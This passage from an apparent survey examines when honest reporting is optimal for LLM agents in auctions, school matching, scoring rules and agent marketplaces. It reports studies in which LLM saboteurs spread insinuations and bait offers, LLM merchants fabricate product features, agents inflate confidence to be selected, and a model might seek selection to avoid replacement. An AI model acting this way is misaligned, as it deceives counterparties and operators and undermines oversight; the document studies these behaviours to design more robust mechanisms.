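These guarantees protect agents that follow a particular bidding rule, which differs from reporting truthfully. In the example with values from 0 to 10 and a fair share of one tenth, an agent draws its bid from the same range whether its value is 9.1 or 10, and it bids nothing if its value is 8.9. An earlier scheme that Lin and colleagues cite, dynamic max-min fairness, comes closer to truthful reporting. Each agent either requests the resource or doesn't, and can secure half of its ideal utility.

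A guaranteed strategy also may not be a best response. If the other nine agents in the telescope example stopped bidding, A could win all 100 rounds it needs by bidding 1 credit each time. It would run out of credits after 50 rounds if it bid 2 each time.

### Honest families under the Boston mechanism

When a rule is not strategy-proof, honest participants can lose because others respond to the rule better than they do. The best-known example is the Boston mechanism, which Boston used to assign more than 75,000 students to schools between 1999 and 2005. Each family ranks schools, and in the first round every school fills its seats from the students who ranked it first, in order of priority. In the second round, it fills any remaining seats from the unassigned students who ranked it second, and so on. Assignments in each round are final, so if a student doesn't get into their first choice,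 their second choice may already be full.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) studies a mix of honest ("sincere") and strategic ("sophisticated") families. One of its examples has three students, here called Dana, Eli and Fay, and three schools with one seat each.

| Student | First choice (value 2) | Second choice (value 1) | Third choice (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Y | X | Z |
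| Eli | Y | Z | X |
| Fay | X | Y | Z |

School X gives priority to Eli, then Dana, then Fay. School Y gives priority to Fay, then Eli, then Dana. The next table shows where each student ends up, with the value to that student in brackets.

| Rule and behaviour | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all honest | Z (0) | Y (2) | X (2) |
| Boston, only Fay honest | X (1) | Y (2) | Z (0) |
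| Deferred acceptance, all honest | X (1) | Z (1) | Y (1) |

If everyone is honest, Dana loses Y to Eli in the first round and then finds that Fay has already taken X. If Dana is strategic, she ranks X first and gets it, because she has priority over Fay there. Fay then applies to Y, where she has the highest priority, but Eli took the seat in the first round, so she ends up with her last choice. Honesty was not Fay's best reply, because she would have got Y by ranking it first.

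Under deferred acceptance, schools assign seats only provisionally, so Fay can still displace Eli at Y. Eli is therefore worse off and Fay better off than under the Boston mechanism.

Pathak and Sönmez prove a general version of this result. Except at their first-choice school, honest students in effect lose their priority to all strategic students. In the equilibrium that students like best, every strategic student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. Some honest students also gain, but at the expense of other honest students. For example, one who ranks a school first can beat another who has higher priority there but ranks it second.

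Boston's records suggest that honest or poorly informed families lost out. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports that nearly 20 per cent of students from 2000 to 2004 ranked two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and that the mechanism left 27 per cent of those students without a place at any school they had listed. Meanwhile, a parents' group with about 180 members was advising families to choose a less popular school as a safe first or second choice. When Boston proposed switching to deferred acceptance in 2005, the group's leader opposed the change.

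### When a lottery breaks ties

Pathak and Sönmez assume that every school ranks all students in a strict order. In practice, many students have the same priority, and a lottery decides between them. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that honesty can be an advantage in that case.

Suppose three students compete for two schools with one seat each, and all three value one school at 3 and the other at 2. If all of them are strategic, each ranks the better school first with probability 0.8 in the symmetric equilibrium and has an expected payoff of 5/3. Now suppose one student always ranks honestly and the others know it. The two strategic students then rank the better school first with probability only 0.6, which avoids some of the competition. The honest student's expected payoff is 9/5, and each strategic student's is 8/5.

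The honest student gains because the others can predict that the student will apply to the better school. Anyone else who applies there must share the lottery with the honest student, so the others apply there less often. This wouldn't work under strict priorities, because a student with higher priority would have no reason to stay away. The advantage also disappears if the others don't expect the student to be honest.

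Honest students can even prefer the Boston mechanism to a strategy-proof rule. In another example by Babaioff and colleagues, there are two schools, again with one seat each, and four students who value the first school at 4. Two of the students are honest and don't want the second school. The other two are strategic and value it at 3.

| Rule | Each honest student expects | Each strategic student expects |
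|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | 2 | 1.5 |
| Deferred acceptance | 1 | 2.5 |

Under the Boston mechanism, a strategic student who was rejected by the first school would probably lose the second one too. Both strategic students therefore apply to the second school, leaving the first to the two honest students. Under deferred acceptance, the strategic students can try for the first school without giving up their chance at the second, so they compete with the honest students for it.

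Babaioff and colleagues prove that in large random markets where all students have equal priority, a constant fraction of both honest and strategic students do better under the Boston mechanism, and a constant fraction of both do better under deferred acceptance. The field studies they review also have mixed results. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, both groups gained from the Boston mechanism and strategic students gained more, while in a Beijing neighbourhood honest students did relatively better. In Amsterdam, students did better under deferred acceptance. Troyan (2012) had already found that earlier results favouring the Boston mechanism were sensitive to the assumption that all students have the same priority.

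### Saboteurs in a simulated market

School-choice models assume that manipulators want something for themselves. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested agents that tried to harm others. They simulated a barter market in which 18 agents traded three goods for 200 rounds. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024. Each agent could produce only one good. Its payoff fell by 1 for each unit it produced and rose by 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it or cheat by taking the goods and sending nothing back.

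Ng and Shen use "honest" to mean only that an agent was not a saboteur. They told the 18 agents to maximise their own utility and said they had no obligation to cooperate, so the agents were not honest participants in the theory's sense. The experiment therefore measures how much harm sabotage did, not whether truthful reporting was optimal.

Ng and Shen first compared eight versions of the market under the same attack. They added four agents programmed always to cheat after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, when cheats made up 16 of the 34 agents. Honest agents did best when a neutral mediator was available. If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. Honest agents' total utility over all rounds averaged 1,556 with mediation and 1,209 when agents could only send messages.

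Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with saboteurs that also used DeepSeek-V3 to write messages and vote on the mediator's rules. They still cheated automatically in every trade. Ng and Shen rewrote the saboteurs' instructions five times in search of a stronger attack. All runs in the table include mediation.

| Attack | Honest agents' utility | Change from programmed cheats |
|---|---|---|
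| Programmed cheats | 1,556 | |
| Version 1, basic sabotage | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2, generic false claims | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3, false claims about real events | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4, targeting well-connected agents | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 5, lying to both sides of a pair | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 6, insinuations and bait offers | 1,350 | −13.3% |

In the strongest attack, honest agents lost profitable trades with one another as well as the goods that saboteurs took. The saboteurs told an agent about a real trade its partner had made, then added a claim about the partner's motives that nobody could check, such as that it was saving its best deals for someone else. They also made attractive offers and then cheated. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with one another, compared with 1,912 when they faced the programmed cheats.

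The 13.3 per cent figure compares one attack with another, not with a market free of attackers, and it comes from a single run of each version. The first version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14 per cent, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trading partners. Because this unexpected change is as large as the main result, it is hard to tell how much of the 13.3 per cent was due to the attack rather than chance.

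Ng and Shen conclude that mediation can be "bent but not broken", because honest agents' utility stayed positive in every round. But the market without any mechanism also stayed profitable overall under the programmed cheats, even in the last 50 rounds. Ng and Shen did not test that market against the strongest attack, so the experiment can't show how much of the resilience came from mediation.

Other safeguards sometimes work better than mediation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports a benchmark of simpler social dilemmas in which language-model agents scored 0.801 with binding contracts, 0.695 with mediation and 0.072 with no mechanism. In Ng and Shen's market, by contrast, honest agents did slightly worse with contracts than with messages alone, because they often declined to sign and completed far fewer trades.

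## Whether language-model agents report truthfully when it is optimal

Even when honest reporting is provably optimal, an agent with no wish to deceive may misreport because it misunderstands the rule, as people often do. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1993 experiment by Kagel and Levin on second-price auctions, in which 67 per cent of bids were above the bidder's value, 6 per cent were below it and 27 per cent matched it. People also make such mistakes when the stakes are high. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Rees-Jones, which found that some applicants for medical residencies submitted rankings that did not match their preferences, although truthful ranking was their best strategy.

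### Sealed bids and ascending clocks

The second-price proof takes some work to find. Suppose A values a block at 10 and is thinking of bidding 8. An honest bid of 10 earns nothing if a rival bids more, while a bid of 8 earns 9 if the highest rival bid is 1. To see that 10 is still the better bid, A has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

In an ascending auction, A can tell at every price whether to stay or quit without thinking about its rivals. The economist Shengwu Li introduced the term "obviously strategy-proof" in 2017 for mechanisms like this, in which the worst outcome of telling the truth is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. The sealed second-price auction is not obviously strategy-proof, because A may earn nothing by bidding honestly and may earn 9 by bidding 8.

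Zhu and colleagues tested whether this difference affects language models, using four models from 2024 and early 2025. Each auction had three bidders, with values drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 49. In the ascending version, the price rose in steps of 0.50, and bidders did not learn when a rival quit. The table shows the average bid minus the bidder's value.

| Model | Sealed second-price bid | Ascending clock |
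|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

On average, all four models bid below their values in the sealed auction and closer to them in the clock auction. Some individual errors were larger than these averages suggest, because overbids and underbids cancel out. Claude's sealed bids missed its value by about 2 on average, but some bids in the experiment missed by 10 to 20.

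An error of this size costs the bidder little. Suppose a bidder with a value of 40 bids 35 against two truthful rivals. Its chance of winning falls from about 67 to 51 per cent, but its expected gain falls only from about 8.9 to 8.5, because in the auctions it loses by underbidding it would have paid nearly its full value. The effect on the allocation is larger, since in about one auction in six the item goes to a rival who values it less.

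The bidders also wrote a short plan before each bid, and these plans suggest that the errors came from choosing the wrong strategy, not from failing to follow it. In the sealed auction, the most common plan was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o's plans hardly changed with the payment rule. It said it would bid below its value in 66 per cent of its first-price plans and 68 per cent of its second-price plans. When a plan included an amount, the actual bid was almost always close to it.

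The clock helped even bidders that did not state the right strategy. Claude quit within 0.27 of its value on average when its plan stated the rule of staying until the price reaches the value, and within 0.43 when it didn't. It is less clear which feature of the clock helped. In experiments with people, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) found that seeing the clock and learning when others quit both improved bidding, while making the decision step by step had no significant further effect.

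### Rankings in deferred acceptance

Zhu and colleagues ran a second test with deferred acceptance, the matching procedure described earlier. Every place stays provisional until the end, so a student who ranks a popular school first does not lose their chance at their second choice. This makes truthful ranking a dominant strategy for the students.

The earlier example with Dana, Eli and Fay shows how a student can lose by being too cautious. If everyone is honest, Fay gets her second choice, school Y. Suppose Fay notices that Dana and Eli both want Y most, decides that she has no chance there, and moves it to the bottom of her list. After X rejects her, she goes to Z, her least preferred school, although Y would have taken her ahead of Eli, who keeps his place there because of her mistake.

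In the experiment, four students competed for four schools with one seat each. Each language-model student received its true ranking of the schools, its priority at every school, and a list of which schools most applicants seemed to favour. To report honestly, it only had to copy its true ranking. The error rate is the share of the six pairs of schools that the submitted ranking put in the wrong order. It was 5.8 per cent for Claude, 7.6 for Gemini, 1.0 for GPT-4o and 2.6 for Gemma. The average of 4.2 per cent is about one wrong pair in every four rankings.

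Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only for certain priority orders, and the experiment used such orders. In this version, the operator picks a student who has top priority at a school and asks whether that school is the student's favourite among those left. If the student says yes, the student gets the place at once.

The rankings recorded under this version contained no errors for any model, but they can miss mistakes because a student who gets a place after one answer never reveals a pair of schools to compare. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the individual decisions and found that Claude made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions. In 13 of those mistakes, it turned down its favourite school. Gemma made 3 mistakes in 210 decisions, and the other two models made none. Since these figures count decisions and the earlier ones count pairs of schools, they don't show whether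 asking step by step reduced errors.

### Explanations that help and prompts that hurt

An operator that can't change the interface may still be able to change the instructions. Zhu and colleagues kept the sealed-bid and full-ranking interfaces and added different text to the instructions. The table gives averages across the four models. Blank cells mark prompts without a comparable matching result.

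| Added text | Average distance of bids from value, before and after | Ranking errors (4.2% before) |
|---|---|---|
| A short explanation of why truth is safe | 3.20 → 1.95 | 0.2% |
| An outline of the possible outcomes | 3.20 → 1.29 | 1.7% |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 → 3.07 | |
| Consider what the others will do | 3.16 → 3.93 | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others think you will do | 3.16 → 3.87 | 9.1% |
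| Everyone is rational, and everyone knows it | 3.16 → 2.13 | |
| Adopt a risk-averse attitude | 3.20 → 4.71 | 18.8% |

The very short safety explanation for students said that a rejection only redirects an application, and that the ranking affects the order in which schools consider a student but not whether they do. With this text, the models got only about one pair wrong in 80 rankings. The version for bidders explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay.

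Prompting the models to think about opponents made them less truthful overall. When asked to consider what other bidders would do, all four models bid further from their values. The share of plans that discussed opponents rose from 28 to 43 per cent, and bidders shaded their bids more to allow for competition that should not have affected them. In matching, Gemma's error rate rose from 2.6 to 14.3 per cent when it had to consider what others thought it would do, while Gemini's fell slightly.

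One prompt about opponents did improve bids. It stated that all bidders were rational and knew this about one another, then asked whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would choose. That wording hints at the answer, and fewer plans discussed opponents. Whether such prompts do harm may therefore depend on whether they lead the agent to predict its rivals' behavior or to look for a strategy that works against any rival.

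The auction results are less certain than they appear in the table. The improvements from the safety explanation and the outline of outcomes are statistically significant when judged as planned comparisons, but narrowly miss significance after a correction for all 20 prompts tested. The harm from considering what others will do remains significant after that correction, while the harm from considering what others think does not. None of these four effects is significant under a stricter test that treats the four models as four observations.

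Advice to think ahead can also increase errors. When students had to consider where they would apply after one rejection, the average ranking error rose from 4.2 to 7.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such prompts give a model more to reason strategically about without helping it conclude that no strategy is needed.

An agent's explanation is a poor guide to whether its report is honest. Bids improved after the safety explanation, but none of the 600 plans repeated its central point. The prompt about worst cases increased the share of plans containing worst-case reasoning from 2 to 43 per cent, but did not clearly improve the bids. An operator who wants to know whether agents report truthfully has to compare their reports with known values.

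Telling bidders about their own standing can have a similar effect to prompting them about opponents. *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) simulated second-price auctions with ten GPT-4o bidders. Some knew their exact value, while others knew only their value group, such as high-value bidders. Those who knew only their group adjusted their bids to their apparent advantage over the others, and bid more steadily once they also knew the group's average value. Because they had to guess their own values, some of the deviation may reflect bad guesses rather than a failure to bid truthfully.

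### More capable models

Zhu and colleagues chose models that could follow the task but still made mistakes, so their main results don't show how often current models err. In an appendix, they report auctions with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the usual description of the second-price rule, these models' bids differed from their values by only 0.03 on average. That is about a hundredth of the error in the main group, so there was almost no error left for the safety explanation to correct.

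Two of these models made large errors again when new wording described the same auction as a menu, in the style of Gonczarowski and colleagues. Bidders were told that their "price to win" was the highest bid by anyone else, and that they would pay this price if they bid more.

| Model | Average distance from value, usual description | Average distance from value, menu description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 8.7 |
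| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 2.24 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid truthfully under both descriptions. In 145 of Claude Sonnet 5's plans, most of which followed the menu description, the model mistook the auction for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best strategy for that format. With three bidders, that strategy is to bid two thirds of one's value. The average value was 24.5, so the mistake should lower the average bid by about 8.2, close to the 8.8 that Zhu and colleagues measured in those plans.

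The menu description was meant to make strategy-proofness easier to see, but it had the opposite effect on this capable model. The model may have relied on the phrase "second-highest bid" to recognise the auction, and the menu description left that phrase out. In the main group, the menu description did not significantly change bids.

Wording also affected bidding in the ascending clock auction. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 quit within 0.49 of its value under one description and within 2.12 under another, written for auctions where bidders' values are correlated. These results cover only auctions, so they don't show whether newer models still make ranking errors in deferred acceptance.

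### Comparing models with people

If models make the same mistakes as people, decades of laboratory research would help operators predict how agents will behave. Shah and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in the September 2026 version of their paper. They compared the models' bids with human bids that they reconstructed from published summary statistics, so the human figures are approximate. Each number in the table is the average distance from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. A dash means there were fewer than 30 usable bids.

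| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, correlated values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock with hidden exits, correlated values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
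| Clock with visible exits, correlated values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

Roughly the same formats were difficult for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as for people. When the five formats are compared in pairs, the one that was harder for people was also harder for GPT-4o in 8 of the 10 pairs. All three models did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and better with a clock than with sealed bids wherever there was enough data.

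The models often erred in a different direction from people. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92 per cent of people's untruthful bids were too high, while 81 per cent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. An operator that corrected for the human tendency to overbid would therefore predict these two models' bids less accurately.

The other two models did not follow the human order. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made very large errors in every format and did worse in second-price auctions than in first-price ones. GPT-5-mini made too few errors in the sealed auctions to rank them. The clock auction is designed to make honest reporting easier, but it can stop a capable agent from reporting at all. GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy at the start and never completed the price-by-price procedure, so it produced no usable data.

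Shah and colleagues also described the sealed second-price auction to bidders as a clock auction in which their bid was the price at which they would automatically drop out. People bid more truthfully with this description. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent, but Gemini's rose from 5.0 to 9.3. Claude's fell from 8.1 to 7.1, although the share of its bids within 2 per cent of its value also fell, from 28 to 7 per cent.

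In a separate simulation modelled on eBay, GPT-4o bidders could raise their maximum bids until the sale closed. With a fixed closing time, the winner made its last increase in the final scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. When late bids extended the sale, this happened in only 2 of 30. Real bidders on eBay and the early Amazon auction site behaved similarly. Waiting leaves rivals no time to react to a bid, and such reactions can put early honest bidders at a disadvantage, but the simulation does not establish that the agents waited for this reason.

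### When a mistake matters

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 sealed-bid auctions with each of two Llama models. Three bidders had values of 40, 65 and 90, and the winner was to pay the second-highest bid. The bidder with the highest value won every auction. It bid exactly its value of 90 in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

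This is a small test of two models from one developer. The winner's value was 90 throughout, so Llama 4 Scout's perfect record does not show that it would bid truthfully at other values. The first run with that model gave a false result because the program that extracted bids took the first number in each response, which was sometimes a step number in the model's reasoning. Albayaydh and Zhao corrected the program and repeated the run, and they report that the error did not affect the other model. They did not keep full transcripts of the auctions, which makes the corrected results harder to check.

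All of these auctions used software that checked each message against the auction's rules. This check did not make Llama 3.1 8B truthful, because a bid of 75 is a valid message and the software cannot detect that the bidder's value is 90.

If the other bidders are honest, the smaller model's mistakes cost it nothing, because any bid above 65 wins the item for 65. But a compromised rival can make the same mistakes expensive, as the next table shows for a bidder who values the item at 90.

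| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 75 | Gain from bidding 90 | Gain from bidding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 (honest) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

An operator that tests agents only against honest rivals, and looks only at who wins and what they pay, could miss this weakness. It would show up only when another participant lied.

Under a Bayesian rule, though not a strategy-proof one, a well-meaning agent's mistakes can change what other agents should report, just as a compromised agent's false reports can. In an earlier example, the tolerance bound guaranteed that truth was optimal only if the chance that at least one of the others would report falsely was at most about 4.8 per cent. If nine other agents each made an independent mistake one time in 30, that chance would be about 26 per cent. Honesty might still be optimal, because small mistakes do less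 damage than the bound assumes, but the bound would no longer guarantee it.

None of these auction and matching experiments included opponents designed to manipulate. The other participants were language models pursuing their own payoffs. Even the harmful prompts only directed agents to think about their opponents and included no claim that anyone was lying. Ng and Shen's market did include saboteurs, and Agrawal and colleagues' market had sellers that could coordinate, but truthful reporting was not a dominant strategy in either market, so it could not serve as a benchmark for measuring mistakes.

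The effect of real manipulators on an honest agent's accuracy therefore has to be inferred. If thinking about ordinary rivals leads an agent to misreport its true value, a warning that some rivals are strategic or compromised might do the same, even under a rule that makes the warning irrelevant. An operator who must give such a warning could add that truthful reporting is still best whatever the others do, though these experiments did not test that combination. Where agents can message one another, a manipulator might try to cause mistakes by talking about competition or misdescribing the rule. Zhu and colleagues have run exploratory tests of false safety explanations on newer models but have not yet released the results.

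## Which assumptions hold in deployed systems of AI agents

Suppose a coordinator asks several agents the same question, and each returns an answer with its confidence that the answer is right. The coordinator has time to use only one answer, so it takes the one with the highest reported confidence. An agent that benefits from being selected then has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

Some designs use explicit bidding. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents with limited budgets bid for the right to send messages, based on each message's predicted value divided by its length. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions the steps of a reasoning task and allocates them by calibrated competence instead of raw confidence. Calibration corrects an agent that is wrong about its own accuracy, but an agent that knows its accuracy may still misreport it to be selected.

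### Why a scoring rule is not enough

The Brier score is a common way to reward honest probabilities. An agent that reports confidence r in its answer earns 1 − (r − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the agent believes its answer is right with probability q, it expects to lose (r − q)² by reporting r instead of q. It should therefore report q if the score is its only payoff.

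Now suppose the agent also gains b from being selected, and the score has weight η. An exaggeration of d costs ηd² on average. If it gets the agent selected, it pays whenever

b > ηd²

For example, suppose A's belief is 0.5 and B reports 0.69. With b = 0.05 and η = 1, A can report 0.7, losing 0.04 on its score but gaining 0.05 from being selected. A larger η narrows the range of profitable lies but never eliminates them, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the exaggeration while the benefit stays the same.

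A's best report also depends on B's. If B reports 0.8, A would have to exaggerate by more than 0.3, which carries a penalty of at least 0.09, so A should report honestly. A compromised B can therefore change A's best report by changing its own report.

### Audited pivot scoring

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a payment rule that removes this dependence. The operator pays each agent

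T = −G − p + (z/ε)(xy + ηS)

- G is the agent's benefit from being selected, which the operator deducts in full.
- p is the agent's VCG charge.
- xy is a credit for a right answer. The place the agent receives is worth x, or zero if the coordinator does not select it.
- ηS is the weighted Brier score.
- z is 1 if the operator audits the answer and 0 if it does not. The operator audits every answer with a fixed probability ε, including answers the coordinator did not use, and divides by ε to keep the average payment the same.

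The table applies the rule to the example, with one place worth 1. The figures are averages over audits and outcomes.

| | A reports 0.5 (the truth) | A reports 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 0.05 |
| Deduction of that benefit | 0 | −0.05 |
| Charge for displacing B | 0 | −0.69 |
| Credit for a right answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The proof follows the one for VCG, but uses the expected credit for a right answer in place of A's own value. The score then breaks ties between reports that lead to the same selection. In one of the paper's examples, before the score was added, an agent with a belief of 0.165 could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without changing its payoff.

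The theorem holds whatever the other participants report. An agent that reports r instead of the truthful q does worse by at least η(r − q)² on average, so telling the truth is its only best response.

The theorem assumes that agents care only about their average payoff in the current round, that they produce their answers before the reporting stage, and that audits do not depend on the reports. Most importantly, it assumes that the operator knows every benefit an agent gets from being selected and measures it in the same units as the payments. The theorem does not cover collusion, and the payments need not balance. With η = 1, each honest agent that is not selected costs the operator at least 0.75 per round on average.

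### What the models reported

The paper tested six agents on 200 web-search queries, with two places for each query. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers held each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence constant, then asked the same model for a final report under different payment rules. In some tests, the agent could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report but did not mark the best one.

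| Payment rule | Calculator | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents crossing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection benefit only | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Benefit and score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Benefit and score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Score, with the benefit deducted | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

The last column counts only agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection. With a selection benefit and no score, average confidence was 0.218 higher than when agents were asked again without payment. Adding the score reduced this difference to 0.070, but about half of the agents who started below the cutoff still crossed it. The calculator seems to have made this incomplete rule worse, perhaps because it showed agents which exaggerations would increase their payoff.

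Deducting the benefit nearly eliminated the distortion. Boutilier's simpler 2011 rule, in the fifth row, did this without the charge or the credit and led to exactly the right selection more often (92.5 per cent of queries against 85.5). The pivot terms help most when agents estimate their payoffs inaccurately. When the researchers added random errors to the payoffs in a simulation, the selection changed in 18.6 per cent of cases under Boutilier's rule and 11.2 per cent under audited pivot scoring.

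These results provide little evidence about unaided agents. The models received a table of payoffs and their initial confidence as a number, so they only had to pick the largest entry in the table to report honestly. The researchers did not test either compensated rule without the calculator.

### When a rival has an outside goal

An attacker who wants the coordinator to act on a false answer benefits from selection, and the operator cannot deduct that benefit. The theorem then fails for the compromised agent but still holds for an honest one, because it places no restriction on what the other agents report. Suppose A believes its answer is right with probability 0.9, and B's true belief is 0.3.

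| B's report | Selected | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff, without the outside goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the truth) | A | 1.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.89 | A | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | B | 0.91 | −0.29 |

A should report 0.9 in every row. B also loses something by raising A's charge here, whereas a losing bidder in a second-price auction can raise the winner's price without losing anything. But if B's outside goal is worth more than about 1.08 per round, B will take the place, and the coordinator will use an answer that is probably wrong.

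The formulas also imply that if A reports honestly, it expects to receive at least 0.75η whatever the others report. Its expected credit is never less than its charge, and its expected score is lowest, at 0.75η, when its belief is one half.

This floor holds only on average. If the operator audits 10 per cent of answers, an honest A that wins against a report of 0.89 pays 0.89 immediately and receives nothing in nine rounds out of ten. It recovers the money through rare, large payments. At this audit rate, the variance of payments in the paper's two test environments was 15 and 30 times as high as with full audits. A compromised rival could make an agent with little cash run out of money before those payments arrive.

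An honest agent's best report does change if it gets benefits from selection that the operator hasn't deducted. If A gains an extra 0.05 from selection that the operator doesn't know about, and the place is worth 1, A does better by exaggerating whenever the cutoff is less than about 0.048 above its belief. Under the score alone, the same benefit makes exaggeration worthwhile when the cutoff is up to about 0.22 above A's belief. In the paper's simulation, a 5 per cent error in the assumed benefit reduced the share of exactly right selections from 100 to 46.5 per cent under audited pivot scoring, and to about 15 per cent under Boutilier's rule. A compromised participant could create such a benefit by bribing A. The researchers also kept all rivals truthful when they calculated each agent's best report, so the guarantee against compromised rivals is supported by the proof but was not tested.

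### What operators use today

*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most major model providers sell faster service in two or three fixed-price tiers. A fixed price gives customers no reason to misstate how much they value faster service, but the benefit of paying for it depends on other customers. Paying for priority gains nothing when there is no queue, and little if compromised accounts have filled the priority tier.

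Harris and colleagues propose a VCG auction instead. It groups requests that begin with the same text, because a server can process that text once and reuse the result. Groups with a higher average bid go first. Within one batch of requests, honest bidding is a dominant strategy. When the researchers drew each request's value independently, the auction raised total value on a real server by 12 to 18.6 per cent over an order that ignored bids. But the values were synthetic, and the researchers set each bid equal to the request's value.

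Agents that trade or delegate work increasingly use A2A, a protocol that specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations have adopted it, and that some of them let agents negotiate real transactions. The protocol does not make honest reporting optimal.

There is little evidence about how agents report in these deployments. The auction used invented values, audited pivot scoring used benchmark tasks, and the marketplace experiment described next was a simulation, so none of them shows how customers' agents report when real money is at stake.

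### Whether payments affect the agent

The theorems assume that whoever chooses the report also cares about the payoff. An AI agent usually reports for an owner, who receives the gains and bears the losses, so a rule can make honest reporting best for the owner without making the agent report honestly.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where language-model merchants wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models fabricated product features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, despite instructions to be honest. The platform could not check the products, so it lowered a merchant's reputation, and therefore its sales, when buyers complained.

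This penalty changed the models' behaviour once a note prompted them to think about their reputation and lost sales. The note appeared only after a merchant's reputation had fallen. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. The penalty harmed the owner throughout, but the agent responded only after connecting it with its own listings.

Inside a single organisation, a payment to an agent may be only a number in a log. It can influence reports if the agent's instructions or training make the agent respond to it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that sub-agents hold information their supervisor cannot see and may pursue goals it did not assign. This is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites comes from simulated conflicts, such as a threat to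 replace a model. If an agent did want to avoid replacement, being selected often might help it do so, and the operator's formula would not account for that benefit.

An agent may also not know its own type. In *IEMAS* (2026), clients and serving agents submit bids and asks for tasks, but each agent's cost, speed and performance vary from one run to the next, so the platform first has to predict them. Even an honest agent can therefore report only an estimate.

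Budgets can also make honest bidding suboptimal, because money spent now is not available later. Suppose A has 7 to spend on two blocks, each worth 10 to it. The highest rival bid is 7 today and will be 2 tomorrow. If A honestly bids 10 today, it pays 7, gains 3 and has nothing left. If it waits, it pays 2 and gains 8. A compromised rival can exploit this by bidding high today for a block it doesn't want.

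Harris and colleagues' bidding agent manages its budget by multiplying all its values by a common factor, which it lowers when it spends too fast. An agent that values early service at 10 but bids 5 would lose to one that values it at 8 and bids 8, so the less valuable request would go first. In their simulations, total value fell by about 10 per cent on average when agents scaled their bids like this. The guarantee for the bidding agent also assumes that competing bids come from a stable distribution, and an attacker that changes its bids over time would violate that assumption.

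### Shared information

The assumption of private values is plausible when users share computing time, since a user can know how urgent a request is without consulting anyone else. It is less plausible when agents answer the same question, because they may rely on the same sources.

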